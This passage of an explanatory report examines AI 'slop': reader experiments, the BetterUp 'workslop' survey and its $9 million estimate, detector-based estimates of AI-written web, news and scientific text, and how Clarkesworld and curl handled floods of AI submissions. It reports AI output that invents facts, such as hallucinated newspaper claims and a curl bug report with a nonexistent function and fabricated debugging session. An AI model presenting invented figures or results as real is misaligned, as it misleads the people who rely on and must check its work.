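A label may also make people more careful. In Hazra and colleagues' experiment, reviewers accepted 77.3% of the edited abstracts when the editors knew AI had written them, compared with 70.6% when the editors didn't know. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.081). Editors who knew changed an average of 211 characters, compared with 245 for those who didn't, so if the improvement is real, it came from better edits rather than more of them.

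### What a direct test would need

To study slop itself, researchers would first need texts that readers had already rated for quality. The three editors in Shaib and colleagues' study often disagreed about what was slop, so each text would need many raters. The experiment could then compare texts that most raters called slop with texts that hardly any did.

An experiment would have to vary quality, authorship and label independently to separate their effects. It would need bad human writing and good AI writing, and it would have to mislabel the source for some readers. If padded human prose wastes as much of a reader's time as padded AI prose, the padding is the cause. If an AI label lowers trust in good and bad texts equally, readers are judging the source. If it lowers trust mainly in the bad texts, readers may be looking more closely because of the label.

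Experiments would need to measure more than readers' ratings, because people can enjoy a text that misinforms them. With the two answers about candle wax, researchers could time the readers and then ask what they would do first. If a reader would pour hot water on the carpet, the answer didn't give them usable advice. For longer texts, readers could predict their score on a test of the contents and then take the test a few days later. If fluent padding makes people overconfident, they should overestimate their scores by more after a padded text than after a plain one.

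To measure the burden, researchers would have to ask some readers to finish a task using the text and penalize them for errors they missed. The researchers could then time how long those readers spent checking and correcting it.

Such an experiment would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, it needs roughly

readers per group = 16 / d²

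Detecting a small difference of 0.2 between two groups takes 400 readers per group, or 800 in all. Testing whether an AI label affects slop differently from good text would require four groups, and about 3,200 readers in all to detect a difference of the same size between the two label effects. Researchers would also need many texts, since a result from one padded answer might depend on its subject. Röttger and colleagues recruited nearly 20,000 readers, so a study of this size is feasible.

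## Surveys of AI-written work received from colleagues

Someone who receives a poor report at work usually has to deal with it, so offices are a good place to study the burden that the experiments on readers didn't measure. Most of the evidence comes from surveys. Many workers say they have received unhelpful AI-generated work, but the best-known estimate of its cost relies on their memories and includes time they would have spent anyway.

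### The BetterUp and Stanford survey

The word "workslop" spread in September 2025 through a Harvard Business Review article by Kate Niederhoffer and colleagues at BetterUp Labs and Stanford's Social Media Lab. They use it for material made with AI that "masquerades as good work" but does little to move the task forward. BetterUp is a leadership coaching platform (Axios, *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds*, 2025).

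BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop* summarizes an online survey of 1,150 full-time US desk workers. Of these, 40% had received workslop in the past month, and 53% admitted to sending it at least some of the time. On average, respondents estimated that 15.4% of the work they received was workslop. Just under half of it passed between colleagues at the same level, according to Fortune (2025), while 18% of respondents had received it from people who reported to them and 16% from managers or others above them. Another BetterUp page, *The hidden cost of AI “workslop”*, reports that 54% of managers had received it, compared with 38.5% of other staff, perhaps because managers review more of other people's work.

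Recipients said that each case took them just under two hours. Half came to see the sender as less capable, 42% saw them as less trustworthy, and 32% wouldn't want to work with them again. But the recipients had just described that colleague's work as bad, and the published results include no comparison with colleagues who write bad memos without AI. Some of the lost trust may also be a reaction to the use of AI itself. *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?* (Tangermann, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI use lowered supervisors' trust regardless of the quality of the work.

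### How two hours became $9 million

The researchers used the time people reported and their salaries to estimate that workslop costs $186 a month per recipient. They then scaled this up to an imaginary company of 10,000 people. If N is the number of employees, p the share who receive workslop, h the hours each recipient spends on it per month and w the hourly wage, then

annual cost = 12 × N × p × h × w

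A later paper by members of the same team, *Workslop* (Liebscher, Lee et al., 2026), gives h as about 3.4 hours, which implies a wage of roughly $55 an hour.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly cost per recipient | 3.4 hours × $54.70 | $186 |
| Recipients in the company | 10,000 × 41% | 4,100 |
| Monthly cost to the company | 4,100 × $186 | $762,600 |
| Annual cost | 12 × $762,600 | $9.15 million |

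With the rounded share of 40%, the total would be $8.9 million, so the published "over $9 million" presumably uses 41%.

BetterUp calls this "a floor, not a ceiling", because it leaves out damaged relationships and staff turnover. However, it also leaves out any time the senders saved, and it counts every minute a recipient spent on the work, including minutes they would have spent on a better version. The company's second page puts the time per case at 1 hour 51 minutes, "about 20 minutes longer" than if the sender had done the work themselves. Alex Liebscher, a BetterUp researcher, gave the journalist Katie Jacobs the same comparison. So only about 18% of the time was extra, which makes a large difference to the total:

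| Assumption | Annual result for 10,000 employees |
|---|---|
| All the reported time counts | $9.2 million lost |
| Recipients really spent 2.4 hours a month, not 3.4 | $6.5 million lost |
| Only the extra 20 minutes per case count | $1.6 million lost |
| Only the extra 20 minutes count, and each sender saved an hour | $3.3 million gained |

The last row is based on an invented figure of one hour and on equal pay for senders and recipients. But if senders saved more than 20 minutes per case, the company gained working time even from documents that annoyed their recipients. It could still lose overall if those documents led to worse decisions.

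The 20 minutes are a guess too, since recipients had to imagine how long they would have spent on a document that nobody wrote. The other estimates aren't very consistent with each other either. At just under two hours per case, 3.4 hours a month is fewer than two cases. If those cases were 15.4% of all the work a person received, that person would receive only about a dozen pieces a month, which is very few. Respondents may have been thinking only of larger documents, or some of the estimates may be wrong.

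The $9 million figure spread anyway. The Next Web's *Harvard Business Review warns AI ‘workslop’ is rotting companies from the inside* (2026) presents it as what low-quality AI output costs companies that went "all-in" on AI, and does not mention that the figure is for a hypothetical workforce of 10,000.

### Bad by definition

The survey gave respondents a definition that covers only bad AI-generated work, so it can estimate how many people think they have received such work, but not what share of AI-generated work is bad. If a colleague used AI to write an excellent report, the recipient had no reason to mention it and may not have noticed that AI was used.

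The researchers also didn't examine the documents, so we don't know how many were AI-written. Russell and colleagues found that inexperienced readers often mistake human writing for AI writing. Office workers know their colleagues' usual style, which should help them tell the difference, but some of the "workslop" they reported was probably bad writing by a person.

People's admissions that they sent such work are in one way more convincing than reports of receiving it, since people have little reason to confess to something they haven't done. But someone who sent a single lazy email could be counted as doing so "at least some of the time".

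BetterUp also has a commercial interest in its findings. In its summary, it claims that team trust "reduces workslop by 61%" and that a confident attitude to AI halves it. It adds that both can be developed and "That's what BetterUp is built for." A survey taken at one time can't show that trust reduces workslop, because having too much to do might make people both distrust their teams and send poor drafts. Liebscher and colleagues are more careful and report only associations. The people more likely to send workslop included those who trusted AI highly, had little say over using it or worked for organisations that encouraged it. Sending workslop was also more common where psychological safety was low, meaning that people were afraid to admit mistakes or raise problems.

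### Later surveys

Liebscher and colleagues found that 38% of 962 desk workers had received workslop and 52.7% had sent some, which is close to the original results. This is probably a reanalysis of much the same responses rather than a replication, since the reported sample size has changed before and Futurism described the survey as still ongoing when the first results came out. A follow-up by Niederhoffer and others, covered in Business Report's *The rise of ‘workslop’*, again has 1,150 respondents, so it may not be new data either. In the follow-up, one in ten people said at least half of the AI-generated material they sent to co-workers was low quality or unhelpful. Many people seem to send bad documents occasionally, and a smaller group does so habitually.

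Other surveys have produced higher figures. CPA Practice Advisor's *Are Managers and Supervisors Guilty of AI ‘Workslop’ Too?* (2026) reports a survey in which more than half of US workers had received workslop from a manager or supervisor, far more than in the BetterUp survey. *ה-AI חסך לכם זמן?* (2026) ("Did AI save you time?"), on the Israeli site Walla, covers an international study in which about 66% of workers had spent extra time checking colleagues' faulty AI output. These figures don't show that the problem has grown, because results depend heavily on whether a survey asks about the past month or about any time at all.

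Lockey and Gillespie (2025), in *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work*, report that 66% of employees who use AI at work have relied on its output without evaluating it. The recipient was therefore sometimes the first person to check the output, though the figure doesn't measure how often it was wrong or someone else had to fix it.

Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,534 Microsoft employees for *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*. They included an open question about good and bad practice when a co-worker uses AI "on work that reaches you", but did not ask about "workslop". The most common answer, from 630 people (63.6% of those who answered), was that the sender should read and verify the work first. Another 21.8% expected the sender to understand it well enough to explain and defend it. One employee described a colleague who had used AI to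 summarise a document and then asked its author whether the summary was correct.

This is better evidence about what recipients mind, because nobody gave them a definition of the fault. It doesn't measure how often colleagues fall short, and employees of one company that makes AI tools may not be typical. Still, the complaints are mostly about the sender's conduct, which is also the focus of Silbey and Hartzog's definition of slop, and fewer are about style. Only 59 people (6%) wanted the work to keep the sender's voice.

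There is some evidence that AI saves time for the people who use it. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports a Gallup survey in which frequent AI users said they spent less time searching and writing, though most reported no change in collaboration. But we can't subtract one survey's losses from another's gains. To find the net effect, researchers would have to time both the sender and the recipient of the same documents, and do the same for documents written without AI.

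### When sending it is wrong

Even if workslop saves a company time overall, usually one person gains the time and another loses it. In *AI Workslop* (2026), published in *Philosophy & Technology*, Karl de Fine Licht of Chalmers University of Technology considers when this is unfair. He first distinguishes workslop from laziness. A report with little substance could come from someone who typed one sentence into a chatbot, or from someone who worked on it all evening but didn't know enough to see what was wrong with it.

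He argues that producing workslop is wrong when it imposes substantial, avoidable and nonredundant burdens on others, and the worker could have prevented them without excessive sacrifice. A burden is redundant if it would have arisen even without AI. If we accept the BetterUp survey's 20-minute comparison, most of the time recipients spent on workslop was redundant. An invented figure presented confidently in a table usually imposes a nonredundant burden, because a person without the figure would more likely have left a gap.

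De Fine Licht also holds that the reason not to harm someone is generally stronger than the reason to produce an equal benefit. In his example, a worker who saves thirty minutes by taking up an hour of a colleague's time can't excuse this by pointing to efficiency. But that exchange is inefficient, since it wastes half an hour overall. A worker who saves two hours by taking up one of a colleague's is a harder case. The colleague still has a complaint, particularly if the extra hour comes out of their evening. But if the employer pays for both people's time and adjusts the colleague's workload, it is less clear that anyone has been harmed.

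Workslop can be permissible when the harm is minor or largely unavoidable, or when colleagues have agreed to treat AI drafts as a starting point. In rare cases, he thinks, it is even required, but only if it prevents a more serious harm, such as severe burnout or a breakdown across several important tasks, and no less harmful option is available. It also can't expose clients, patients or the public to grave risks, because they haven't agreed to accept those risks. For example, an exhausted doctor isn't obliged to let AI write unreliable clinical notes.

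### A junior employee with a deadline

Suppose a hotel chain manager asks a junior employee at 4 p.m. to compare three towel suppliers by 9 a.m. the next day. The employee has a language model write six tidy pages with a table of prices. Checking the prices against the suppliers' quotes would take an hour.

On de Fine Licht's account, the employee acts wrongly if they have a free hour but send the report unchecked, and a colleague spends the morning discovering that two of the prices are invented. A lost morning is a substantial loss, an hour's work would have prevented it, and a hurried draft written without AI would probably not have contained invented prices.

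If the employee also has to finish the payroll by six, and a colleague agrees to take a rough draft and check the prices, the employee may send the draft. The colleague's agreement matters more than any warning on the document. Microsoft employees objected to "please verify" labels because the labels leave the checking to a recipient who may not have agreed to do it.

This example is hard to turn into a case where workslop is required. Even if the payroll would otherwise be late and nobody can extend the deadline, the employee could forward the three quotes with an apology. That takes two minutes, and nobody would mistake it for a finished comparison. If the employee instead sends the AI draft with the prices clearly marked as unchecked, the draft no longer masquerades as good work, so it may not be workslop. De Fine Licht's argument for required cases seems to work best for rough drafts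 that are labelled as such, which are much less controversial.

He also separates wrongdoing from blame. The employee in the first version may have reasonably believed that the model had looked up the prices, or may have seen the manager punish people who asked for more time. The manager set the deadline and could have offered training or assigned a second person. De Fine Licht therefore wants organisations to start with workloads, incentives and training, and to keep formal sanctions mainly for high-stakes work and for people who repeatedly and deliberately pass their work on to others.

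Tangermann mentions one chief executive who banned AI-written internal messages and another who threatened to fire the next person to send unedited ChatGPT output. De Fine Licht expects heavy-handed rules to make people hide their use of AI. Fear of punishment could also stop junior employees from admitting that a report will be late.

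## Measurements of how much published text is AI-written

The workplace surveys depend on people's memories of documents that the researchers never saw. Published text is easier to study because anyone can take a random sample and test it. Recent estimates of the share involving AI range from about 9% for American newspaper articles to 89% for biomedical papers. The estimates differ partly because some researchers count any text that AI has edited, while others count only text that is mostly AI-written. All of these studies measure authorship, so none of them gives the share of published text that is slop.

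### Correcting a detector's count

The most direct method is to run an AI-text detector over a sample and count the texts it flags. This count includes some human-written texts and misses some AI-written ones. Let p be the true share of AI-written texts, t the share of those texts that the detector catches (the true-positive rate) and f the share of human-written texts that it wrongly flags (the false-positive rate). The share it flags overall is

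q = pt + (1 − p)f

Solving for p gives

p = (q − f) / (t − f)

If a detector flags 12% of articles, with f = 2% and t = 95%, then p = 0.10 / 0.93, or about 10.8%. The next table shows how p changes with f when t is 95%.

| Share flagged | f = 1% | f = 2% | f = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 11.7% | 10.8% | 9.8% |
| 3% | 2.1% | 1.1% | 0% |

An error of one percentage point in f changes the first estimate by about a tenth. When the detector flags only 3% of texts, the same error can double the estimate or reduce it to zero.

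In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a detector flagged 16 of 1,571 .edu pages (1.03%) in samples from early 2026. It also flagged about 0.5% of .edu pages from 2021 and 2022, when there was hardly any AI text to find, so we would expect about eight of the 16 to be false alarms.

Researchers usually estimate a detector's false-positive rate, f, by running it on text from before ChatGPT. That text has to be the same kind as the text they are studying. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, set a detector to flag 1% of human-written text in standard test collections. On web pages from before 2022, it flagged 4.5% of those in English and 28.5% of those that combined English with another language. The false positives tended to come from the same sites, so the detector may have been reacting to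 page templates rather than prose. If the researchers had trusted the 1% figure, they would have concluded that AI wrote about 5% of English-language pages before ChatGPT existed.

The true-positive rate is harder to estimate because nobody has a large sample of real web pages known to be AI-written. Researchers have to generate test texts themselves or use others' collections. These texts can differ from what people publish, especially if they come from old models or nobody has edited them.

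### New articles and the whole web

The best-known estimate for the web comes from Graphite, a search-marketing company whose first study covered 65,000 web addresses. According to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025), new AI-generated articles briefly outnumbered human-written ones in November 2024, and the two were roughly level afterwards. The AI share was well below the 90% of online content that a 2022 Europol report estimated AI would generate by 2026.

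Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, published in May 2026, covers 55,400 English-language articles and averages the results of three detectors. The share of new articles written mostly by AI reached 35.9% within a year of ChatGPT's release. It was 49.6% in the first quarter of 2025 and 49.9% a year later.

With about half of articles flagged, detector error barely changes the estimate if Graphite's tests are right. The detectors wrongly flagged an average of 1.7% of articles from before ChatGPT and caught about 98.9% of AI-written test articles. Correcting for these errors lowers the estimated AI-written share from 49.9% to 49.6%. But the AI-written test articles were all unedited, and drafts edited by a person may be common on commercial sites. The sample also includes only pages tagged as articles for search engines, so it leaves out shops, company home pages and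 much else.

Other studies find less AI text among new pages. Dolezal and others, at Imperial College London, the Internet Archive and Stanford, took 33 monthly samples of English-language websites. The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform and weirdly cheerful* reports that about 35% of new sites were wholly or partly AI-generated by mid-2025. Bestvater and colleagues also found 35% for pages dated after ChatGPT's release, but only 10% to 15% of pages in their samples had a date, according to Pew Research Center's methodology.

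Most of the web is older than this, so the share among all pages is lower. The table compares the main estimates.

| Study | What the researchers sampled | Date | Detector | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphite | New English-language articles | Early 2026 | Average of three | 49.9% |
| Dolezal and others | New English-language websites | Mid-2025 | Pangram | About 35% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English-language pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | Open Pangram | 35% |
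| Bestvater and colleagues | All English-language pages | July 2026 | Open Pangram | 10% |
| Visokay and colleagues | All English-only pages | August 2026 | Open Pangram and Binoculars, corrected for error | 32.8% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages | August 2026 | The same, but Open Pangram alone for non-English pages | About 24% |

The two estimates for all English-language pages are hard to reconcile. Both teams ran Open Pangram on pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, only a month apart, but one estimate is 10% and the other is 32.8%. Bestvater and colleagues didn't correct their 10% for detector error, but this explains little of the gap. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of human-written pages and catches 72% of AI-written ones, as it did in one of Visokay and colleagues' tests, the correction raises 10% to only 12.7%. The corrected figure would reach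 32.8% only if the detector missed more than 70% of AI-written pages. That seems unlikely, since Pew checked some of its samples with a commercial version of the detector and got fairly similar totals.

The teams also chose pages and settings differently. Visokay and colleagues kept only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, and they estimate that long pages are about twice as likely as short ones to contain AI text. Bestvater and colleagues used a stricter threshold, which flagged about 1% of old pages rather than 4.5% but may also have flagged fewer pages with light AI editing. Nobody seems to have run both procedures on the same pages, so we can't tell which figure is more accurate.

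In the more elaborate of the two analyses, Visokay and colleagues sampled 5.1 million pages from 2019 to 2026 and jointly estimated the detectors' error rates and the share of AI text. Their 95% interval for all languages, 22.9% to 24.4%, is still probably too narrow, because their model doesn't account for the fact that pages on the same site tend to resemble each other. They also found that Binoculars flagged AI-written web pages hardly more often than human-written ones, so nearly all the information comes from one detector.

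The estimate for non-English pages, 17.0%, is less certain. Open Pangram caught only 36% of the AI-written texts in the non-English tests, so the correction nearly triples the share of pages it flagged. The AI-written test texts came from 2023-era models, and more than half of the non-English pages were in languages that the tests didn't cover. If the detector actually catches 50% of AI-written non-English pages, the estimate falls to about 12%.

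The two teams agree more closely on where AI text appears. Both found it about twice as common on .com sites as on .org sites, and least common on .edu and .gov sites.

They also agree that the total is still growing. Visokay and colleagues estimate that the share of pages with AI text rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. The total can rise even though Graphite's figure for new articles has been flat since early 2025, because adding articles that are half AI-written to a web that is a quarter AI-written raises the overall share. That doesn't explain why growth sped up, though. About four-fifths of the increase since 2021 came from the sites with the fewest important links to them, such as those of small businesses and local organisations, and many of their pages wouldn't count as articles in Graphite's sample.

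### Newspapers

In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran Pangram on 186,000 articles that 1,500 newspapers published online in summer 2025. It flagged about 9% as partly or fully AI-generated. If Pangram made errors at the rates Graphite measured, the corrected share would be 7.4%. Other researchers have found that commercial versions of Pangram produce almost no false positives. If that holds for these articles, 9% is about right.

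AI text was more common in small local papers and in articles about the weather and technology. At the Washington Post, the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal, opinion pieces were 6.4 times as likely as news articles to contain it, and prominent public figures had written many of the flagged pieces. The researchers checked 200 flagged articles by hand and found that 96.5% of the authors hadn't disclosed using AI.

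### Words that are too common

The second method estimates AI use across a body of texts instead of classifying each one. Researchers work out how often certain words would have appeared if earlier trends had continued, then treat the excess as a sign of AI use. Epidemiologists estimate excess deaths in a similar way, by comparing deaths in a pandemic year with the number expected from earlier years. Kobak and others applied the idea to biomedical abstracts in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024).

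A simple version uses the same algebra as the detector correction. Let q be the share of papers that contain a marker word, h the share we would expect without AI, and m the share of AI-assisted papers that contain the word. Then the share of AI-assisted papers is

a = (q − h) / (m − h)

If a share h of human-written texts contains a word, and a share q of later texts does, then at least (q − h) / (1 − h) of the later texts are AI-assisted, assuming that only AI caused the rise. This is a lower limit because it treats every AI-assisted text as containing the word. In the medical abstracts that Czuma studied, the share containing "underscore" rose from 0.73% to 4.60%, which implies that at least 3.9% of the later abstracts were AI-assisted. One word gives a weak lower limit because most AI-assisted abstracts don't contain it. A list of words can give a much higher one. If we expected 20% of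 papers to contain at least one word on the list and 60% do, at least half are AI-assisted.

*Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) uses 379 marker words and the full texts of open-access papers to estimate that 89% of papers from the end of 2025 had excess AI vocabulary. This is a share of papers, not of text, so a researcher who asked a chatbot to polish two paragraphs of an otherwise human-written paper could add to the total. A full paper also has many more places for such edits than an abstract.

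Words can also become more common for reasons other than AI use. Kobak and others left "mitogenome" out of one of their charts of excess words for 2016 because most of the increase came from a single journal. More recently, researchers may have picked up words like "underscore" by reading AI-assisted papers, which would make the estimate too high. The estimate will be too low if authors delete the words best known as signs of AI writing before submitting.

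A related method, the Alpha estimator, estimates the mixture of human and AI writing that would best explain the adjectives in a whole group of papers. Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, applied it to abstracts on arXiv, a server where researchers post papers. For computer science abstracts from 2020 to 2022, it attributed 13.1% of review papers and 1.9% of other papers to AI, apparently because review papers already resembled AI writing before AI was used to write them. They therefore corrected the later figures with the formula for detector error, using a separate f for each type of paper, and also ran Pangram on a sample.

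| Computer science abstracts | 2023, Alpha | 2025, Alpha | 2023, Pangram | 2025, Pangram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review papers | 12.9% | 28.2% | 7.4% | 43.3% |
| Other papers | 6.2% | 18.9% | 2.7% | 23.3% |

Both methods show that the share of AI-generated papers has risen steeply and is higher among review papers, but their estimates for reviews in 2025 differ by 15 percentage points. Because ordinary papers are far more numerous than reviews, Elazar and Antoniak estimate that AI-generated ordinary papers outnumber AI-generated reviews by almost six to one. A rule aimed at reviews would therefore miss most AI-generated papers.

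Researchers have used both approaches on peer reviews, the reports in which experts assess submitted papers. According to Visokay and colleagues, Liang and others inferred AI use from changes in word frequencies, while Russo and others ran the detector GPTZero on reviews for the ICLR conference and subtracted an estimated false-positive rate. Subtracting without dividing by t − f gives a lower limit. In the example with 12% flagged, it gives 10% instead of 10.8%. Russo and others also report that AI-assisted reviews raised papers' scores and their chances of acceptance.

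### Whether anyone sees these pages

The AI-written share of published pages can differ a lot from the AI-written share of what people read, because some pages are never opened. Search results offer some evidence about what people read, but the two main studies suggest different conclusions.

The Star's *AI-generated writing was taking over the Internet. But then something unexpected happened* (2026) reports that Graphite also examined Google results in October 2025 and found that humans had written 86% of the articles there, compared with about half of new articles. Graphite thinks publishers noticed that AI articles did badly in search, which would explain why their share stopped growing. But search results include old articles. If half of the results dated from before ChatGPT and about half of the rest were AI-written, only about 25% would be AI-written even if the ranking ignored authorship.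 Graphite also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it helps companies rank higher in search results.

He, Govindan and colleagues (2026) conclude in *DeGenTWeb* that Bing seems to treat AI-written sites much like others. They classify whole sites rather than single pages, and give an example of why page-by-page detection is risky. If 5% of sites are mostly AI-written and a detector wrongly flags 1% of the rest, about one in six flagged sites is a mistake, even if the detector misses nothing. Their software therefore scores 15 pages from each site with the Binoculars detector and classifies the site by the distribution of the scores. It wrongly flagged only 0.12% of human-written sites, which would cut the mistakes in that example to about one in 45 flagged sites.

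The researchers then searched Bing for 10,000 how-to questions between February and August 2025. Of the sites in the results that they could classify, 13.6% were mostly AI-written, and 43.8% of the searches had at least one such site in the top ten. In the web archive, 20.9% of sites that first appeared in the first half of 2026 were mostly AI-written. That figure covers only new sites, while the Bing results include sites of every age, so the lower share in Bing's results isn't evidence that Bing hides AI text. The sites' positions in the results are more informative, with a median of 12th for mostly AI-written sites and 11th for other sites.

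These are minimum figures, because Binoculars misses text from many of the latest models. In September 2026 the researchers made 67 sites with an updated AI website builder, and their software didn't recognise any of them.

Links between sites give another rough indication of how much AI text people see. Visokay and colleagues divided sites by PageRank, a score based on the number and importance of the sites that link to each one. On the most central sites, such as WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, 11.6% of pages contained AI text, compared with 27.5% on the least central. Someone following links would therefore come across less AI text than someone opening pages at random, although none of these studies counted visits.

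### From authorship to slop

Detectors don't measure quality, so these shares include useful pages as well as slop. DeGenTWeb found some of the more obvious slop on 18 sites that shared one advertising account and had more than 290,000 posts in total. Each site covered a narrow topic, such as eggs, and credited every post to an invented author with an AI-generated portrait. Another site's car-maintenance guides all began with a stray formatting code, almost certainly left over from a chatbot's answer, which suggests that nobody read them before publication.

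Studies of prevalence estimate the share of pages that are AI-written, but nobody has a good estimate of what share of those pages are slop. If 24% of pages are AI-written and one in ten of those is slop, AI slop makes up 2.4% of all pages. If three in four are slop, it makes up 18%.

A few researchers have measured particular faults in AI text. In the newspaper study, flagged articles were 8.2 times as likely as human-written ones to contain hallucinated claims. AI text was also more common at small papers, which may have fewer people to check facts, so AI may not be the only cause. Dolezal and others tested six common beliefs about how AI text affects the web. According to the abstract in FlowingData's *Estimating how much text on the internet is generated* (2026), more AI text was associated with less variety in meaning and a more positive tone. They found no statistically significant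 loss of factual accuracy or variety of style, though AI pages could still be less accurate by an amount too small for their test to detect.

To measure slop, researchers would have to draw a random sample of published pages and ask people to rate them without knowing whether a person or an AI wrote them. Raters would need to know each page's purpose to judge its relevance. The researchers could then run an AI detector to estimate how much of the poor text was AI-written. They would also have to choose whether to sample pages equally, which would show how much slop exists, or in proportion to visits, which would show how much of it people encounter.

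Nobody seems to have done this yet. The editors in Shaib and colleagues' study rated a collection that included AI-written articles by design, so their 34% figure can't be generalized to newspapers. Zamaraeva and colleagues' blind ratings of "rather than" came closer, but they cover only one phrase.

Editors would often disagree about which pages are slop, which is a harder problem than the cost of hiring them. A page that only one of three editors calls slop would count if one vote were enough but not if a majority were required, so researchers would have to publish the share under each rule. To estimate a share of around 10% to within three percentage points, they would need about 385 pages. If three editors spent ten minutes on each page, the work would take about 190 hours and cost less than $9,000 at the rates Shaib and colleagues paid.

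## Institutions that had to deal with AI-written submissions

Magazines and software projects that accept submissions have to read whatever arrives and decide what to do with it, even without a good estimate of how much text is slop. Clarkesworld, curl, Wikipedia, arXiv and LinkedIn have all had to make rules for handling it. Their rules differ, partly because turning away a good submission harms some of them much more than others.

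### Clarkesworld

Clarkesworld, a science fiction and fantasy magazine, pays 12 cents a word for stories of 1,000 to 22,000 words, or $120 to $2,640 a story. It is one of the few paying magazines that take stories from unknown writers without a fixed submission period. Its editor, Neil Clarke, wrote in a post republished by the AI Incident Database (2023) that he had noticed more spammy submissions since early in the pandemic. Plagiarism spiked towards the end of 2022, and people then discovered chatbots.

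Black Gate's *Flood of AI-Written Fiction Shuts Down Clarkesworld Submissions* reports that Clarkesworld had typically received about ten stories a month that it judged to be plagiarised. By 20 February 2023, its editor, Neil Clarke, had banned more than 500 accounts that month, according to *Sci-fi magazine Clarkesworld flooded with AI-generated work* (2024). Gizmodo reports that 50 AI-generated stories arrived before noon that day. According to Willison's summary of Clarke's post, 38% of the month's submissions led to bans. Clarke closed the magazine to new stories.

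The stories weren't hard to recognise. Clarke told Fortune (2023) that they were badly written and had "absolutely no hope" of selling. People sent them anyway because videos on YouTube and TikTok promoted writing with ChatGPT as an easy way to make money, and trying it took almost no effort. If a 5,000-word story has one chance in 10,000 of earning $600, submitting it earns six cents on average, which is too little to justify a week of writing but may justify a minute with a chatbot. The magazine had to deal with each story however long it took to write, and while submissions were closed, new writers lost a place to send their work.

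Clarkesworld's guidelines already banned AI-written and AI-assisted stories when it closed to submissions, according to MetaStellar. The ban alone hadn't kept them out. The magazine later reopened, and Futurism reports that Clarke's spam filter was "holding things at bay", though he had warned in 2023 that business as usual wouldn't be sustainable.

### curl's bug bounty

curl is free software for transferring data over the internet. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, puts the number of installations at perhaps thirty billion, in devices from phones to kitchen equipment. From April 2019 the project paid a bounty to anyone who found a security vulnerability. By the time the programme ended, it had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, as Stenberg writes on the page that includes *The pressure*.

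Stenberg (2025) writes in *Death by a thousand slops* that more than 15% of reports used to identify real vulnerabilities. By early July 2025, only about 5% of that year's reports had done so, and about 20% were AI slop. In his slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), he examines one such report. The function named as the cause doesn't exist, the crash doesn't happen, and the reporter's supposed debugging session is made up.

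Checking each report took three or four people, who spent between half an hour and three hours each. That is 1.5 to 12 hours of work per report. If a share s of reports is genuine, then

hours of checking per genuine vulnerability = hours per report / s

The curl team would spend 10 to 80 hours reviewing reports for each real vulnerability if 15% of reports were valid, and 30 to 240 hours if 5% were. These figures are rough, since an obvious fake may take less time to review than a real flaw, but some of the seven team members had only about three hours a week for the project.

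Stenberg first tried to deter people from sending slop. In May 2025 he began asking every reporter whether they had used AI, and banning anyone who submitted slop. OSnews quotes him as saying then that the project had not seen "a single valid security report done with AI help". According to LWN, the question worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting they had used AI, and banned users could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. Stenberg decided against charging a fee to submit a report because international payments are a nuisance and a fee would also deter people with real findings. The bounty ended on 31 January 2026.

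By then his view of AI-assisted reports had changed. He knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections, according to a report quoted in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*.

| Period | Reports received | What they were like |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Less than half the 2025 rate | More than 15% identified real vulnerabilities |
| First half of 2025 | About two a week | About 5% real, about 20% AI slop |
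| April 2026 | About twice the 2025 rate | 15–16% real, with slop no longer a problem |
| One week in October 2026 | About ten a day | Recent reports all involved AI, and were mostly accurate but too long |

Better AI tools are a more likely reason for the improvement in curl's reports than the end of its bounty. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg lists more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, whose developers told him they were seeing the same rise in volume and quality, and those projects can't all have ended a bounty that winter. The missing reward may explain some of the sharp drop in curl's reports in February, but curl had also moved its reporting to a different website at the same time, and reports surged again after it moved back in March, still without a bounty.

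### When the reports became accurate

AI-assisted reports have since helped curl a lot. *A curl audit by Aisle* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that engineers at the security company Aisle used AI tools to find 35 of curl's published vulnerabilities, more than any other group or person has found. Stenberg credits both the tools and the skilled people who backed up the tools' findings.

But better reports didn't reduce the team's work. If the number of reports doubles and the share of genuine ones triples, the team has six times as many vulnerabilities to fix and document. In *The pressure*, from May 2026, Stenberg wrote that he was spending almost all his working time on security reports and that his wife had voiced concern about his hours for the first time. The slides quote a similar calculation by Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560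 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each, without fixing anything, would take 1,780 hours and cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan.

In November 2026 curl received a batch of reports that it had asked for. Anthropic runs a service that scans important open-source software for security flaws, and it sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's initial verdicts:

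| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Real vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last report had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it described. Still, 41 of the 45 reports identified something that needed fixing. Stenberg considers them high-quality but thinks they far too often labelled bugs as vulnerabilities, though curl had also recently tightened its criteria for vulnerabilities. He found the reports excessively long, even for simple problems, and thought human-written ones were still easily better in this respect.

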